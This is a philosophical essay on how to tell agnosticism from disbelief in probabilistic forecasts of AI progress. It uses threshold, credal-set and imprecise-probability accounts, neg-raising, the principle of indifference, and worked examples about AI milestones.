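# Agnosticism and Disbelief in Probabilistic Forecasts of AI Progress

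## Not believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement

A probabilistic forecast of AI progress gives the chance that AI systems will reach some milestone, usually by a given date. Such forecasts come from surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms and individuals who publish their estimates. A forecaster who does not expect a milestone by its date may think it will not happen by then, which is disbelief, or may have considered the question and reached no view, which philosophers call agnosticism or suspended judgement. Either forecaster might naturally say "I don't think so" when asked whether the milestone will be reached by that date.

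Thomas Huxley introduced the word "agnosticism" in 1869 for his position on spiritual matters, as Ferrari and Incurvati recount in *The Varieties of Agnosticism* (2021). People now use the word well beyond religion. In *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, Archer mentions people who say they are agnostic on whether a certain candidate will win a presidential election, and a forecaster can be agnostic about AI in the same sense.

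A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is 70% likely. A forecasting question asks whether some event will happen, normally by a deadline, and comes with rules for deciding the answer. The people running the question decide the answer once the facts are known, and this decision is called resolution. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast after resolution by comparing the probability with what happened. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their actual credence.

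### Four people and one claim

Let p be the claim that by the end of 2030 an AI system will be able to do every fully remote job. Ruth believes p. Tom disbelieves p, meaning he believes that no AI system will be able to do every such job by then. Ines has spent several evenings on the evidence and is undecided. Karl has never thought about p.

Write Bp for "believes that p" and ¬ for "not". The four then look like this:

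| Person | Bp | B¬p | Has considered p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | no | yes |
| Tom | no | yes | yes |
| Ines | no | no | yes |
| Karl | no | no | no |

The formula ¬Bp ("does not believe that p") is true of Tom, Ines and Karl, while B¬p ("believes that not-p") is true only of Tom. The formulas differ only in the scope of the negation. In ¬Bp the negation applies to the whole claim that the person believes p, while in B¬p it is part of what the person believes.

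Anyone consistent who believes ¬p does not also believe p, so B¬p implies ¬Bp, but the converse fails. In the usual logic of belief, a person believes whatever is true in every possible world that her beliefs leave open. Ines's case needs only two such worlds, one where AI can do every remote job by the end of 2030 and one where it cannot. Since p is false in one and ¬p is false in the other, she believes neither. Inferring B¬p from ¬Bp requires the extra premise that the person has made up her mind (Bp or B¬p). People often assume this in conversation, usually without noticing.

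The orthodox view equates Tom's disbelief in p with belief in ¬p. Lord (2019), in *Suspension of Judgment, Rationality's Competition, and the Reach of the Epistemic*, notes some motivation for another view, on which disbelief is a negative way of settling p itself and requires no competence with negation. The choice between these views makes little difference for forecasts, because on either one Tom has settled the question and will act as if p were false.

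Karl is harder to place, because the two belief columns of the table do not separate him from Ines. The philosopher Friedman (2013) points out in *Suspended Judgment* that cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, and that it would be absurd to say they had suspended judgement on it. The same distinction applies to claims people can understand. Her readers understand the claim that Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but until she raised it, most of them were not agnostic about it because they had no view on it at all. Ferrari and Incurvati draw the same distinction by tying attitudes to answers. When asked whether p, Ruth can express her attitude with "yes", Tom with "no" and Ines with "can't say". For someone who cannot understand the question, they suggest "What?!", which does not answer it.

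A person can also reject both p and ¬p without being agnostic, by thinking that the claim has no truth value. Friedman's example is a person who thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether Rick is tall. Someone who thinks a claim about "every fully remote job" is too vague to be true or false is in the same position. Resolution rules make this position harder to defend by specifying which jobs count, what "do" means and who checks.

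### Symmetry and consistency

Suspending judgement on p is the same as suspending judgement on ¬p. Rosa, in *Logical principles of agnosticism*, takes this equivalence to be part of the nature of suspension. Friedman also assumes it, though she concedes that it is not beyond dispute. She notes that the grammar fits, since a person is agnostic about *whether* God exists, never agnostic *that* God exists.

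Belief and disbelief lack this symmetry, so we can tell Ines from Tom by asking two questions. Both say no when asked whether they believe that AI will be able to do every remote job by the end of 2030. When asked whether they believe that AI will *not* be able to, Tom says yes, but Ines still says no.

Symmetry does not require perfect balance, however. Friedman allows that an agnostic may favour one side, so long as she has not decided which is true. Ines might find failure by 2030 somewhat the likelier outcome and still be agnostic. (Some philosophers go further and identify suspension with a middling credence, a proposal that both Friedman and Rosa reject.)

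Suspending judgement on a claim also constrains a person's other beliefs. Rosa starts from two minimal requirements, that one has reason not to believe p while suspending judgement on p, and reason not to disbelieve p while suspending judgement on p. A more demanding candidate is that if a person's beliefs together entail a claim, she ought not to hold all of them and suspend judgement on that claim. By symmetry, she also ought not to hold all of them and suspend judgement on a claim whose negation they entail.

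This last rule is easy to break with a claim like p, because p is about *every* remote job. Suppose Ines is confident that no AI system will be able to do the work of a remote trade negotiator by the end of 2030. Her belief entails ¬p, so she has already taken a position on p, even if she calls herself agnostic and feels agnostic when she thinks about the whole economy. People can make the same mistake with dates. If the claim is false for 2035, it is also false for 2030, so nobody can consistently disbelieve the 2035 version and suspend judgement on the 2030 version.

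This is probably too strong as a strict rule. The preface paradox, which Rosa discusses for ordinary belief, raises the same difficulty. An author believes each sentence in her book but, knowing that she makes mistakes, expects at least one of them to be false. Similarly, a careful forecaster could consider two hundred remote occupations, believe of each that AI will manage it, and still suspend judgement on whether AI will manage all two hundred. Calling her irrational seems harsh. Under a weaker rule, modelled on the principles that Rosa finds easiest to defend for belief, she has only *a reason* to avoid this combination of attitudes, and her knowledge that she makes mistakes may outweigh it.

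Someone who suspends judgement on simple claims need not suspend judgement on a compound of them. In Rosa's example, a card is lying face down, and I may suspend judgement on whether it is a jack and on whether it is a queen, but not on whether it is both, since I know that is impossible. Similarly, Ines can be agnostic about whether AI will first reach the milestone in 2029 and about whether it will first do so in 2030, while being certain that it will not first do so in both years. Someone who answers "can't say" to several questions can therefore still have definite beliefs about how the answers are related.

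### Whether suspension is an attitude of its own

The obvious difference between Ines and Karl is that Ines has considered p. On the traditional definition, someone suspends judgement when they have considered a claim and neither believe nor disbelieve it. Friedman thinks this definition is wrong. In her view, an agnostic has an attitude towards the question, a roughly neutral opinion, rather than merely lacking beliefs.

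Friedman gives counterexamples to accounts that define suspending judgement in terms of lacking belief. Suppose two readers consider whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One sees that she has no evidence and suspends judgement. The other has only begun to think about it when the plumber arrives, and he drops the subject. Both have considered the claim and neither has a belief about it, but only the first is agnostic. Actively resisting belief either way isn't enough for agnosticism either. A man with a horror of spiders may refuse to form any belief about their eyesight because he wants to avoid the subject of spiders, without taking a position on how well they see.

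The next repair is to require that the agnostic lack belief for reasons to do with evidence and knowledge. Friedman imagines a man who is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to find out whether they exist. NASA then announces a test, with the results still to come. The news removes his reason for being agnostic, but he does not stop being agnostic the moment he hears it. Something else must therefore make him agnostic, and it must have been there before the announcement, because the only relevant change in him was a loss. Friedman takes it to be an attitude of indecision. The argument does show that agnosticism can continue without the reason for it. The further conclusion that what remains is an attitude rests largely on elimination, and Friedman admits that she has not eliminated every rival.

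Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, defends a version of the older definition. He replies to the plumber case that the interrupted reader *stopped* considering the question but never *finished*, much as a cook called to the door has stopped cooking without having cooked the meal. On his account, a person suspends judgement when she neither believes nor disbelieves a claim as the direct result of an examination she completed. The examination can be brief, even poor, but it has to be a real attempt to find out, and it must leave her unable to judge on the information she has. A pedestrian who cannot tell whether an approaching car will stop has not thereby committed himself to anything about the car. Guilielmo adds that neutrality cannot be what distinguishes suspension from other attitudes, because wondering whether p and imagining that p are neutral too.

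Guilielmo's reply to the plumber case seems right, but he and Friedman still disagree about whether a person could become agnostic through a blow to the head or a brain operation. Friedman wants to allow this. Guilielmo rules it out because the person has not examined the question. The disagreement seems to matter little for forecasting.

The two accounts mostly agree on the cases that come up among forecasters. Neither counts Karl or the man with the plumber as agnostic, and neither counts someone who looked into AI timelines five years ago and has since completely forgotten where she stood. Guilielmo explains the last case by saying that her examination of the question no longer causes her lack of belief, so she would have to consider the question again. The traditional definition therefore works for forecasting if "considered" means that the person completed the inquiry and is still undecided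 because of its outcome. It remains disputed whether Ines is reporting a position or a failure to reach one when she says "can't say".

Agnostics can also differ in whether they think evidence is possible and whether they look for it. Ferrari and Incurvati observe that two people may both neither believe nor disbelieve a claim while disagreeing on whether anyone could in principle get evidence about it. Lord distinguishes keeping a question open, which disposes a person to look out for relevant information, from burying it, which disposes her to ignore such information. For example, one agnostic about p may read every new evaluation of AI systems, while another has stopped looking because he thinks nothing measurable today is evidence about 2030. Both will answer "can't say" now, but only the first is likely to have a different answer next year.

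### Hearing "I don't think so"

Suppose an interviewer asks Ines whether AI will be able to do every remote job by the end of 2030, and she replies, "I don't think it will." Her reply literally means ¬Bp, which is true of her, but her listeners will probably hear B¬p and conclude that she agrees with Tom. Linguists use the term neg-raising, short for negation-raising, for this tendency to interpret a negation on the main verb as though it belonged to the clause that follows. For example, "Jo doesn't think that Bo left" conveys that Jo thinks Bo didn't leave (An and White, *The lexical and grammatical sources of neg-raising inferences*, 2019).

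Linguists explain the effect in two main ways. Syntactic accounts place an unpronounced negation in the subordinate clause and connect it by grammar to the one that the speaker pronounces, classically through a rule that moves the negation upwards. Pragmatic accounts leave the negation where it is and put the work on the hearer, who assumes that the speaker has an opinion. The hearer then reasons as follows:

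1. She believes p or she believes ¬p (the hearer's assumption).
2. She does not believe p (what she said).
3. So she believes ¬p.

The reasoning is valid, but its first premise is false of Ines. The earlier inference from not believing p (¬Bp) to believing not-p (B¬p) failed because it lacked this premise.

Because that premise is only an assumption, context can cancel it. An and White illustrate this with Bill, who does not know who killed Caesar and is not sure that Brutus and Caesar were alive at the same time. A hearer who knows this about Bill, and then learns that he doesn't believe Brutus killed Caesar, will not conclude that Bill believes Brutus did not kill Caesar.

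An and White tested how regular the inference is by asking 1,108 online participants about 925 English verbs, in first and third person and in present and past tense. Participants used a slider from 0 to 1 to rate how likely it was that a speaker who said, for instance, "I don't think that a particular thing happened" meant that she thought it didn't happen. "Think" and "believe", followed by a full clause, were clearly neg-raising verbs, while "know" and "say" were not. The researchers deliberately stripped the sentences of content, so their results show how people interpret these verbs with little context.

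The evidence from running text is more mixed. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) examines a test set with 85 items in which a first-person "know", "believe" or "think" is negated. In 41 of them, the speaker was taken to believe that the embedded claim was false, which is the neg-raising reading. Another 39 were classed as disagreement, and in 5 the embedded claim followed as true. A rule that always applied the neg-raising reading would have been wrong on more than half of the items. These figures combine "know" with the other two verbs, so they don't give a rate for "I don't think" on its own, but they suggest that disbelief can't be reliably inferred from the words alone.

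Suppose the head of an AI company says, "I don't think AI will do every remote job by 2030," and a newspaper reports that she expects AI to fall short. The newspaper is almost certainly right if she had just listed obstacles that she expects to remain in 2030. But if she had just explained that she cannot judge how fast AI systems will improve, she is in Bill's position and has no view, so the newspaper has reported a forecast she didn't make.

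Other verbs carry less of this risk. According to *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (2025), "predict" is not a neg-raising verb, so "I don't predict it will rain" cannot mean that I predict it will stay dry. The same paper cites a generalisation from the linguistic literature that neg-raising verbs do not take embedded questions. English speakers do not say "I don't think whether AI will get there", so a speaker who wants to report suspended judgement has to use a different verb, as in "I don't know whether it will". Saying "I don't know *that* it will" does not work, because in the first person and present tense it can again suggest that the speaker thinks the answer is no, as An and White note.

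Stating a credence as a number avoids the ambiguity of "does not believe". If Tom gives p a credence of 0.03, he is committed to 0.97 for ¬p, so he is clearly not agnostic. It is less obvious what number Ines, who suspends judgement about p, should give.

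## Whether a single probability can express having no view

The simplest suggestion is that Ines should give a number somewhere in the middle. Choose a threshold t, higher than one half. On the threshold account, a person believes a claim if her credence in it is t or more, disbelieves it if her credence is 1 − t or less, and suspends judgement if her credence falls between those values. (Philosophers call the part about belief the Lockean thesis.)

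Suppose t = 0.8, so that a person believes a claim if their credence in it is at least 0.8 and disbelieves it if their credence is at most 0.2. Suppose also that p is again the claim that by the end of 2030 an AI system will be able to do every fully remote job. Ruth, whose credence in p is 0.9, believes it. Ines, whose credence is 0.4, suspends judgement, and Tom, whose credence is 0.03, disbelieves it. Karl has never considered p and has no credence in it, so he has none of the three attitudes. The account also preserves the symmetry of suspension, because whenever a credence x lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so does 1 − x.

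A stricter version would count only a credence of exactly 0.5 as suspending judgement. The philosopher del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, rejects this with the example of a lottery that has 500,001 winning tickets and 500,000 losing ones. A ticket holder's credence that she will win should be about 0.5000005, but surely she should still suspend judgement on whether she will.

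The wider band fits some published forecasts less well. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and reads a survey as showing that the median AI researcher puts it at 5–10%. With t = 0.8, Alexander is agnostic about extinction and the median researcher disbelieves in it. With t = 0.92, a researcher at 5% still disbelieves, but one at 10% is agnostic. The forecasts give no basis for choosing t. It is also odd to say that Alexander has no view, since he says he has thought about the question a lot and offers 33% as his conclusion. That is a definite view on how likely extinction is, even though it leaves open whether extinction will happen.

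The threshold account is one of several proposals for relating belief to degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the existing solutions as elegant but incompatible with one another.

### Ten milestones at 50%

The threshold account works less well when applied to several claims at once. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. She treats them as independent, meaning news about some would not change her credence in the others. If the threshold t is 0.8, the account implies that she suspends judgement on all ten.

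The chance that all ten milestones arrive is 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.1%, so she disbelieves that they all will. The chance that none arrives is also 1/1024, so her credence that at least one will is 99.9%, and she believes it. Three milestones would have been enough to produce the same disbelief and belief, with credences of 12.5% and 87.5%.

If the milestones were ten tosses of a fair coin, the forecaster should be almost certain of at least one head, because we know how coins behave. But if she wrote 50% each time because she knew nothing about any of the milestones, it would be strange for her ignorance about ten separate questions to make her nearly certain about a question that combines them.

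Real AI milestones are unlikely to be independent, because faster progress would bring many of them forward together. Suppose the forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and gives each milestone a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. Each milestone still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all ten arrive is 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.05¹⁰, or about 30%, and the chance of at least one is about 70%. She therefore suspends judgement on these claims too. The difficulty returns with eighteen milestones, because the chances are then 19.9% and 80.1%, and she again disbelieves that all will arrive and believes that at least one will.

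### Friedman's argument and del Rio's reply

In *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief* (2013), Friedman developed this difficulty into a general argument against the idea that suspending judgement is just having a certain credence. She starts from the norm that a person may suspend judgement on an ordinary claim that could be true or false if they have no evidence for or against it.

In one of her examples, a woman has to say whether snowflakes from around the world match a certain shape. She has no idea what shapes snowflakes take or how common each shape is. She may suspend judgement about each snowflake. It seems she may also suspend judgement on whether at least one matches and on whether they all do, since for all she knows every snowflake has that shape.

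Now suppose suspension were a band of credences with a lower limit x above 0. If she has credence z in each of n independent claims, her credence that all of them are true is zⁿ, which falls below x when n exceeds log x / log z. With z = 0.5, that takes three claims if x = 0.2 and fourteen if x = 0.0001. However low the limit, her credence that all the claims are true will fall below it if there are enough of them, and her credence that at least one is true will similarly rise above any upper limit short of 1. The band must therefore include every credence strictly between 0 and 1.

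Del Rio accepts the argument up to this point and supports it with his own example. In it, you know that an urn contains one or more marbles and nothing else, and that each marble is red or blue, but you know nothing about how the marbles were chosen. You may surely suspend judgement on whether they are all red. By symmetry, you may then suspend judgement on whether they are *not* all red, that is, whether some are blue. So you may suspend judgement on both "all are blue" and "some are blue", however many marbles there are.

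If suspension of judgment covers every credence between 0 and 1, then belief requires a credence of 1 and disbelief a credence of 0. Tom, whose credence is 0.03, would then be an agnostic, as would anyone else who forecasts AI progress without claiming certainty. This account therefore can't distinguish Tom's attitude from Ines's.

Friedman also argues that even this band is too narrow. Consider all the exact lengths that a table might have. There are uncountably many of them, and a person's credences in them cannot add up to more than 1. At most ten lengths can have a credence of 0.1 or more, at most a thousand can have a credence of 0.001 or more, and so on. All but a countable number must therefore have a credence of exactly 0. Yet a person with no evidence about the table may suspend judgement on its exact length. Friedman concludes that a person may sometimes suspend judgement on a claim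 in which she is required to have a credence of 0. (The exact instant at which an AI system first becomes able to do some job would work just as well as the table.)

Del Rio (2022) rejects this part of Friedman's case in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*. He points out that although most lengths must have a credence of 0, no particular length must. A person could give 2 metres a credence of 0.1 if she adjusted her other credences to fit. Her evidence therefore permits a positive credence in that length, and only her other credences can require it to be 0. On the view Friedman is attacking, having such a positive credence would count as suspending judgement on that length.

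Friedman might answer that it is arbitrary to favour 2 metres over 2.001 metres when the evidence doesn't distinguish them. But del Rio also questions whether the person in this example lacks evidence in the relevant sense. He compares Philo, who has a ticket but no idea what it is for, with Sophie, who knows that hers is one of uncountably many tickets in a lottery with a single winner. Philo may obviously suspend judgement on whether his ticket will win. Sophie is as confident as anyone can be that hers will lose, and it would be odd to say that she may be agnostic about it. Someone who has to give each exact length a credence of 0 is in Sophie's position, so the norm about missing evidence, though very plausible for Philo, no longer helps Friedman. This seems to defeat the argument about lengths.

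Del Rio nevertheless agrees with Friedman that no single credence, and no band of them, amounts to suspending belief. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* gives different reasons for rejecting the view that belief is a credence of 1. Imagine a raffle with a million tickets and one winner. Credences should match known chances (the Principal Principle), so your credence that a particular ticket will lose should be 0.999999. It also seems reasonable to believe that the ticket will lose, but you could not do both if belief required a credence of 1. Some philosophers deny that statistics alone can justify a belief. Del Rio replies that the problem also arises for everyday beliefs, such as that a computer will still be on its desk a second from now, because on some interpretations of quantum mechanics even this has a chance slightly below 1.

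The view that every belief has a credence of 1 also conflicts with the usual rule for updating credences on evidence. Under that rule, a credence of 1 can never fall, so anyone who believed p could never rationally come to doubt it. The view also makes it impossible to be surer of one belief than another, or to lose a little confidence in a claim and go on believing it. Philosophers introduced credences partly to describe these cases.

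Defenders of the view reply that credences vary with context. The philosopher Daniel Greco says he normally has a credence of 1 that his computer shows the right time, but not when someone invites him to bet his life on it for a penny. Del Rio is unconvinced, because he would refuse such a bet and still believe it was 5:26.

Del Rio argues that ranges of probability don't solve the problem either, and concludes that there is no good way to define belief, disbelief and suspension in terms of credences alone. We could stop using the three attitudes, treat them as fundamental, or let something besides credence help determine which one a person has.

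Brössel and Eder, in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, take the last of these options. They describe a person who has several methods of reasoning from her evidence and weights each by how accurate it has been. Her credence is the weighted average of the probabilities these methods yield. She believes a claim only if every method with any weight gives it a high probability, and disbelieves it only if every such method gives it a low one. In strong suspension of judgement, all her methods give middling probabilities, while in weak suspension, some give high probabilities and others give low ones.

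Suppose that our forecaster has two methods and trusts them equally. Extrapolating from recent AI progress gives each of the ten milestones a 99% chance, and comparing AI with earlier technologies gives each a 1% chance. Suppose also that each method treats the milestones as independent. The results are as follows:

| Claim | Extrapolation | Comparison | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given milestone arrives | 99% | 1% | 50% |
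| All ten arrive | 90% | almost 0% | 45% |
| At least one arrives | almost 100% | 10% | 55% |

Her methods give conflicting results on all three claims, so she weakly suspends judgement on each, which Friedman thinks she should be able to do. With these numbers, the same would be true of any list of up to twenty-two milestones.

But suppose a forecaster gives 99.9% of the weight to a method that gives some claim a 99% probability, and 0.1% to a method that gives it 10%. Her credence is 98.9%, but on this account she counts as suspending judgement because of a method she barely trusts. Brössel and Eder accept that a person may believe one claim but not another in which she has a higher credence. Many forecasters would find it hard to accept that someone with a credence of 98.9% is suspending judgement.

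### The 50% rule and the principle of indifference

Even if a middling credence doesn't prove that someone is agnostic, there might be a particular probability that a person with no view ought to give. The traditional way to find it is the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Alexander applies this principle to a claim and its negation. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?", whose answer is about as uncertain as an answer can be. He thinks you should give it 50% unless you have a specific case for another number, and that your uncertainty alone isn't such a case.

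Suspending judgment about p also means suspending judgment about ¬p, so a number that expresses having no view should be the same for both. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so each must be 0.5, which supports this rule.

You cannot give 50% to every claim you know nothing about, because some of those claims are related. Suppose you know nothing about bloxors, and so give 50% to their being greeblic and 50% to their being both greeblic and smooth. That leaves 0% for their being greeblic but not smooth, although you know nothing about that either.

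Forecasts with dates have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about when AI will reach some milestone, except that it has not done so yet. If she divides the possibilities into "by the end of 2030" and "not by then", the principle of indifference gives 1/2 for the first. But she could divide them in other ways:

| Possibilities treated as equally likely | Chance by the end of 2030 | Attitude if t = 0.8 |
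|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030; not by then | 1/2 | Suspension |
| By the end of 2030; later in the 2030s; after that; never | 1/4 | Suspension |
| In 2026; in 2027; in 2028; in 2029; in 2030; later or never | 5/6 | Belief |
| By the end of 2030; in each of the seven decades from 2031 to 2100; after 2100; never | 1/10 | Disbelief |

Her knowledge is the same in every row, but she could count as agnostic, a believer or a disbeliever depending on how she happened to list the dates.

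Alexander himself criticises an argument of this kind in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. In his example, a hundred-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth, and somebody lists a hundred ways the encounter could end. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium, and they kill everyone in only one of the scenarios. If each scenario is given a 1% probability, the starship seems fairly safe, and adding more harmless scenarios would make it seem safer still. Alexander objects that nobody has shown the scenarios to be equally specific or equally likely.

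One could make the same complaint about Alexander's 50% rule if someone applied it to dates. "By the end of 2030" covers only a few years, while "not by the end of 2030" covers all later times and never. Alexander could reply that he meant the rule for total uncertainty, and that anyone who understands a question about 2030 already knows something relevant. That is a fair defence, but it means the rule very rarely applies, since we always know more about an AI milestone than about bloxors. He is still right on the more modest point that a person who gives a milestone 1% needs some reason to think it improbable, and that "nobody knows" is not such a reason.

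Some people are content to divide the probability by judgement. A commenter on the philosopher Richard Chappell's post *Judgmentalism vs Non-commitalism* (2015) imagines a muddled lecture on three rival theories, from which the audience learns only their names. The commenter would give each theory 1/3. If two of them sounded like versions of the same idea, the commenter might instead give those two 1/4 each and the other 1/2. Someone unsure which division to use could average them, giving about 29% to each of the similar theories and 42% to the other. This method always produces a number, but the number depends on an impression of how similar the theories are, so it reflects a little evidence, though mostly ignorance.

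Others think that some questions should get no number. *On the suspension of belief and disbelief* (2011), a blog post, quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who places the completely impartial agnostic about God at exactly 50%. Dawkins says that people who think the question is unanswerable in principle, like the question of whether your red is the same as my green, should refuse to give any probability. This exception would not cover a forecasting question with a deadline and clear resolution rules, because someone will eventually be able to answer it. The post goes further than Dawkins and treats agnosticism in general as a state in which one cannot assign even a vague credence.

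### What 50% leaves out

Two people can give the same probability for very different reasons. Suppose an AI system is about to attempt a series of similar programming tasks, and we ask Carla and Deepak how likely it is to complete the first one. Carla knows nothing about the system and considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, so she says 50%. Deepak started out like Carla but has since watched the system complete 49 of 98 such tasks, so he also says 50%.

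Statisticians represent states like these with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads a person's probability over the possible success rates. The forecast for the next task is the mean of the distribution, a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Carla has Beta(1, 1), and after 49 successes and 49 failures Deepak has Beta(50, 50). Their forecasts separate as soon as the system starts work:

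| Forecast | Carla, Beta(1, 1) | Deepak, Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Next task, before any results | 1/2 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Next task, after one success | 2/3 = 67% | 51/101 = 50.5% |
| Next task, after ten successes in a row | 11/12 = 92% | 60/110 = 55% |
| All of the first ten tasks, before any results | 1/11 = 9% | 0.15% |

The last row shows that Carla and Deepak disagree even before they see any results. Carla thinks ten successes in a row are about sixty times as likely as Deepak does, because she takes seriously the possibility that the system is excellent. The tasks are not independent for her, since each success would make her expect more successes. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about ten related milestones would be wrong to multiply 0.5 by itself ten times to get the probability of reaching them all.

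In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes used the term "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence adds weight even if it doesn't change the probability, as when Deepak's 98 observations left his forecast at 50%, where it began. Philosophers call a probability resilient if further evidence would change it only slightly. A probability with a lot of evidence behind it is usually resilient, which is why a success moves Deepak's forecast by half a percentage point and Carla's by seventeen.

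Low probabilities can be sensitive to new evidence too. Two forecasters with the priors Beta(3, 97) and Beta(0.03, 0.97) both give the next task a 3% chance of success, so both disbelieve that the system will succeed. After one success, the first forecaster's probability rises to 4%, while the second's jumps to 51.5%. The second forecaster was pessimistic mainly because she thought the system almost certainly couldn't do tasks of this kind at all, and a single success shows that it can.

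One remedy is for forecasters to report how far their probabilities would move. The reader who commented on the three theories in *Judgmentalism vs Non-commitalism* suggests that forecasters say whether two more weeks of thought would probably shift their probability a lot or a little. Carla could say, "50%, but the next result will move me by about 17 points." A success would take her to 67% and a failure to 33%. She thinks these outcomes are equally likely, so she can't say which way her forecast will move, and her expected future forecast is still 50%. If she expected to end up higher, she should raise her forecast now.

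This is easy for Carla because she knows what kind of evidence is coming and how to respond to it. A forecaster considering whether AI will be able to do every remote job has no series of similar trials. She would have to guess how much she might learn from the next generation of AI systems or from a better argument about their limits. We would still learn more from her guess than from a bare 50%, if she named the evidence she had in mind.

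However, a forecast's resilience doesn't tell us whether the forecaster is agnostic. Deepak has plenty of evidence but is just as undecided as Carla about whether the next task will succeed. Brössel and Eder describe a similar contrast between a fair coin and an unproved mathematical conjecture. Someone who gives 50% to heads thinks 50% is the right credence, while someone who gives 50% to the conjecture knows that the right credence is 0 or 1 but can't work out which. Deepak's forecast resembles the one about the coin. If a forecaster gives 50% to an AI milestone because she can't tell whether current methods are almost sure to reach it or almost sure to fail, her forecast is closer to the one about the conjecture.

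### Whether to ask for a better number

Chappell argues that a person with no view need not withhold a probability. He uses the name "judgmentalism" for the view that nobody is ever required to suspend judgement, because some credence would always be at least as reasonable. He is drawn to a stronger version, on which some credence is always *better* than suspending judgement. The opposing view, non-commitalism, is that we sometimes ought to make no commitment.

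Chappell's reasons are partly practical. Suspending judgement protects you from being wrong, but he thinks it is a kind of intellectual cowardice if your aim is to find the truth. He would rather people made a tentative judgement and changed it later if necessary. He also thinks judgmentalism gives a good reply to sceptics. Suppose Ines gives p a credence of 0.4, and a critic says the evidence is too poor to justify this. Ines can ask what credence would be better. If the critic says 0.1, they have something to argue about. If the critic says no number is justified, Chappell would say the critic has not offered a serious alternative.

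The best reply to someone who asks for a better credence is that a critic can show a number is unsupported without having a replacement. For example, the forecaster who reached 1/4 by dividing the future into four periods had no reason to choose that division, and others would have given her 5/6 or 1/10. This is a good criticism, and it applies equally to any number we might suggest instead, so asking us for a better one does not answer it.

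Readers of Chappell's post make similar points. One describes someone deciding whether to eat less chocolate to avoid cancer. Her evidence consists of conflicting studies and a grandparent who ate chocolate for years and stayed healthy. Several starting probabilities seem about equally plausible, and the evidence is so weak that whichever one she picks will largely determine her answer. Another reader imagines someone who can't interpret the evidence but happens to form the belief it supports. The reader says that this person got lucky and that withholding judgement would have been more rational.

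Chappell replies that there is a single rational set of starting probabilities. An ideal reasoner would begin with it and update on her evidence, so she would always have a credence to give. But he concedes that suspending judgement is often a reasonable policy for people with limited abilities. He sees no obvious reason to pick an arbitrary number rather than withhold judgement, and he says he doesn't mean his view as advice.

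These concessions matter for forecasting because human forecasters have limited abilities and can't look up the rational starting probabilities. If Ines says she can't choose between 0.1 and 0.7, it doesn't help to tell her that an ideal reasoner could. Chappell's question is much more effective against a critic who rejects every number but plans as though p were false. Such a critic is relying on a low probability, and it is fair to ask him what it is and why he holds it.

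## Ranges of probability and uncommitted belief

Ines could also answer with a range. Suppose she puts the chance that AI will be able to do every remote job by the end of 2030 (our claim p) between 5% and 70%, and finds that her evidence favours no single figure in that range. This is an imprecise forecast, written [0.05, 0.70]. She can give a range and still be clear about her own opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that declining to name a probability could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary.

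### Lower and upper probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's opinion. Each function gives every claim under discussion an exact probability and obeys the laws of probability. A claim's lower probability is the lowest value any function in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion.

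The member who gives p the highest probability gives ¬p the lowest, so the upper probability of p is 1 minus the lower probability of ¬p. Suppose Tom, who disbelieves p, also prefers not to give an exact figure and says "at most 5%".

| Person | Range for p | Range for ¬p | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | [0.05, 0.70] | [0.30, 0.95] | 0.65 |
| Tom | [0, 0.05] | [0.95, 1] | 0.05 |

Tom and Ines have almost the same lower probability for p, so anyone who heard only those numbers would think they agreed. Their upper probabilities show that they disagree, because Tom rules out anything above 5% and Ines allows up to 70%. Their lower probabilities for ¬p show the same difference, since Tom's is 95% and Ines's is 30%.

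If a claim's lower probability measures how far the evidence supports it, then the width of the range, which is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of p and ¬p, measures how far the evidence supports neither. The width is 0.65 for Ines, 0.05 for Tom, and always 0 for anyone with an exact credence. The philosopher Franz Huber concludes that orthodox probability does not allow for evidence that has no bearing on a question.

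A credal set contains more information than its ranges do. Ines might give p a range of [0.05, 0.70] for 2030 and [0.10, 0.85] for 2035. The ranges overlap, but every function in her set gives p at least as high a probability for 2035 as for 2030, so she is certain about how the two compare.

Credal sets also help with the ten milestones that a forecaster put at 50% each. To estimate the chance that all ten arrive, she had to assume something about how they were related, and she got 0.1% under one assumption and about 30% under another. If she has no view on how they are related, her set can include every possible relationship. The chance that all ten arrive then lies between 0 and 50%, and the chance that at least one does lies between 50% and 100%.

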